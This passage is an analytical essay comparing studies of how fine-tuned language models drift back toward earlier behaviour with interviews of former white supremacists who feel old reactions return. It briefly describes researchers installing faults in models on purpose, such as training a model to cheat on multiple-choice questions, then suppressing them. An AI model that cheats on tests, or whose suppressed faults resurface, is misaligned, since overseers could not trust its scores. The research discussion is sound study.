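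Ji and colleagues report that the models with more positive training not only fell faster but also ended up with worse scores than the others. A spring that pulls in proportion to its stretch would explain the faster fall, but it would not make the two curves cross, so the crossing needs further explanation. One possibility is that a model trained on 10,000 favorable film reviews has had enough practice with film reviews to pick up a new way of writing them more quickly. Researchers could check this by training another model on 10,000 reviews of mixed opinion before the negative ones.

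The corresponding claim about people would be that ardent converts, under the same pressure, end up less attached to their new creed than lukewarm converts. Nobody appears to have tested this. Showing that ardent converts change more would not be enough, because they start out more attached.

The interviews provide weak evidence of the opposite, from only a couple of cases. Jackson had built a new identity around civil rights activism, and he caught himself within half an hour. Bonnie had found little to replace her old identity, and Simi and colleagues saw few signs that she could distance herself from it. On their account, Jackson's new politics may have helped him, but so may his 15 years outside the movement.

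Commitment might protect a convert but not a model because it changes the pressure the convert meets. A committed convert marries within the faith, moves closer to the temple and stops seeing people who mock it. In the elasticity experiments, every model in a comparison received the negative examples that the researchers chose, regardless of how much positive training it had had. A comparable test on humans would have to expose ardent and lukewarm converts to the same pressure, and even then the ardent ones could argue back or leave the room.

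The interviews fit another part of the theory better. Ji and colleagues also found that models with more pretraining returned faster. Simi and colleagues expect old reactions to linger most when the old identity filled a person's whole life and cut them off from outsiders. In both cases, more earlier experience should make a return more likely. But the interviews do not test this expectation, because Simi and colleagues did not compare deeply involved members with those on the edge of the movement. They leave the effect of members' social ties to later studies.

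### Interviews and copied models as evidence

The interviews are detailed but a weak basis for percentages. There is no list of former white supremacists to sample from, so the researchers found people through earlier research contacts, former extremists with a public profile, and referrals from partners and other interviewees. These methods are unlikely to reach someone who drifted out easily at 22 and rarely thinks about it, so the share who found leaving difficult, 74 out of 89, is probably too high for former members in general. The interviewees were also recalling their own pasts, so their accounts are subject to the usual distortions of memory.

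The word "addiction" is also a problem. Simi and colleagues note that people often describe bad conduct in medical terms, which can relieve them of responsibility. They do not claim that hate is an addiction in the clinical sense. For the comparison with models, the label matters less than the reports of particular involuntary reactions to particular triggers.

Even those reports need a comparison group. Jackson said that he had reacted like Archie Bunker, the bigoted father in an American television comedy, who never belonged to a neo-Nazi group. Many fathers who have never joined such a group would object to a daughter's boyfriend on racial grounds, and Jackson might have had some of the same reaction if he had never joined one. To learn how much the movement added, researchers would need to interview similar men who stayed out of it. The same problem arises with the suppressed model, which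 seems to relapse after ordinary fine-tuning until it is compared with the untreated model, which also got worse.

Experiments on models can supply that comparison, because researchers can copy a model exactly, give only one copy the treatment, and expose both to the same later training. They can also examine the model's internal activity. Melanie wanted somebody to play the old music to former members and "watch what fires in our brains", and Simi and colleagues recommend brain imaging for future work. Gupta and colleagues have already done something similar with models by tracing leftover errors to particular attention heads.

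But the experiments are small in other respects. Most of the models had 20 billion parameters or fewer, and Ji and colleagues lacked the resources to test elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment. Researchers also installed many of the faults on purpose, shortly before suppressing them. The former white supremacists had spent years in their movement, among friends who shared its beliefs, and left for reasons of their own. A model trained to cheat on multiple-choice questions with 2,000 examples has no comparable history.
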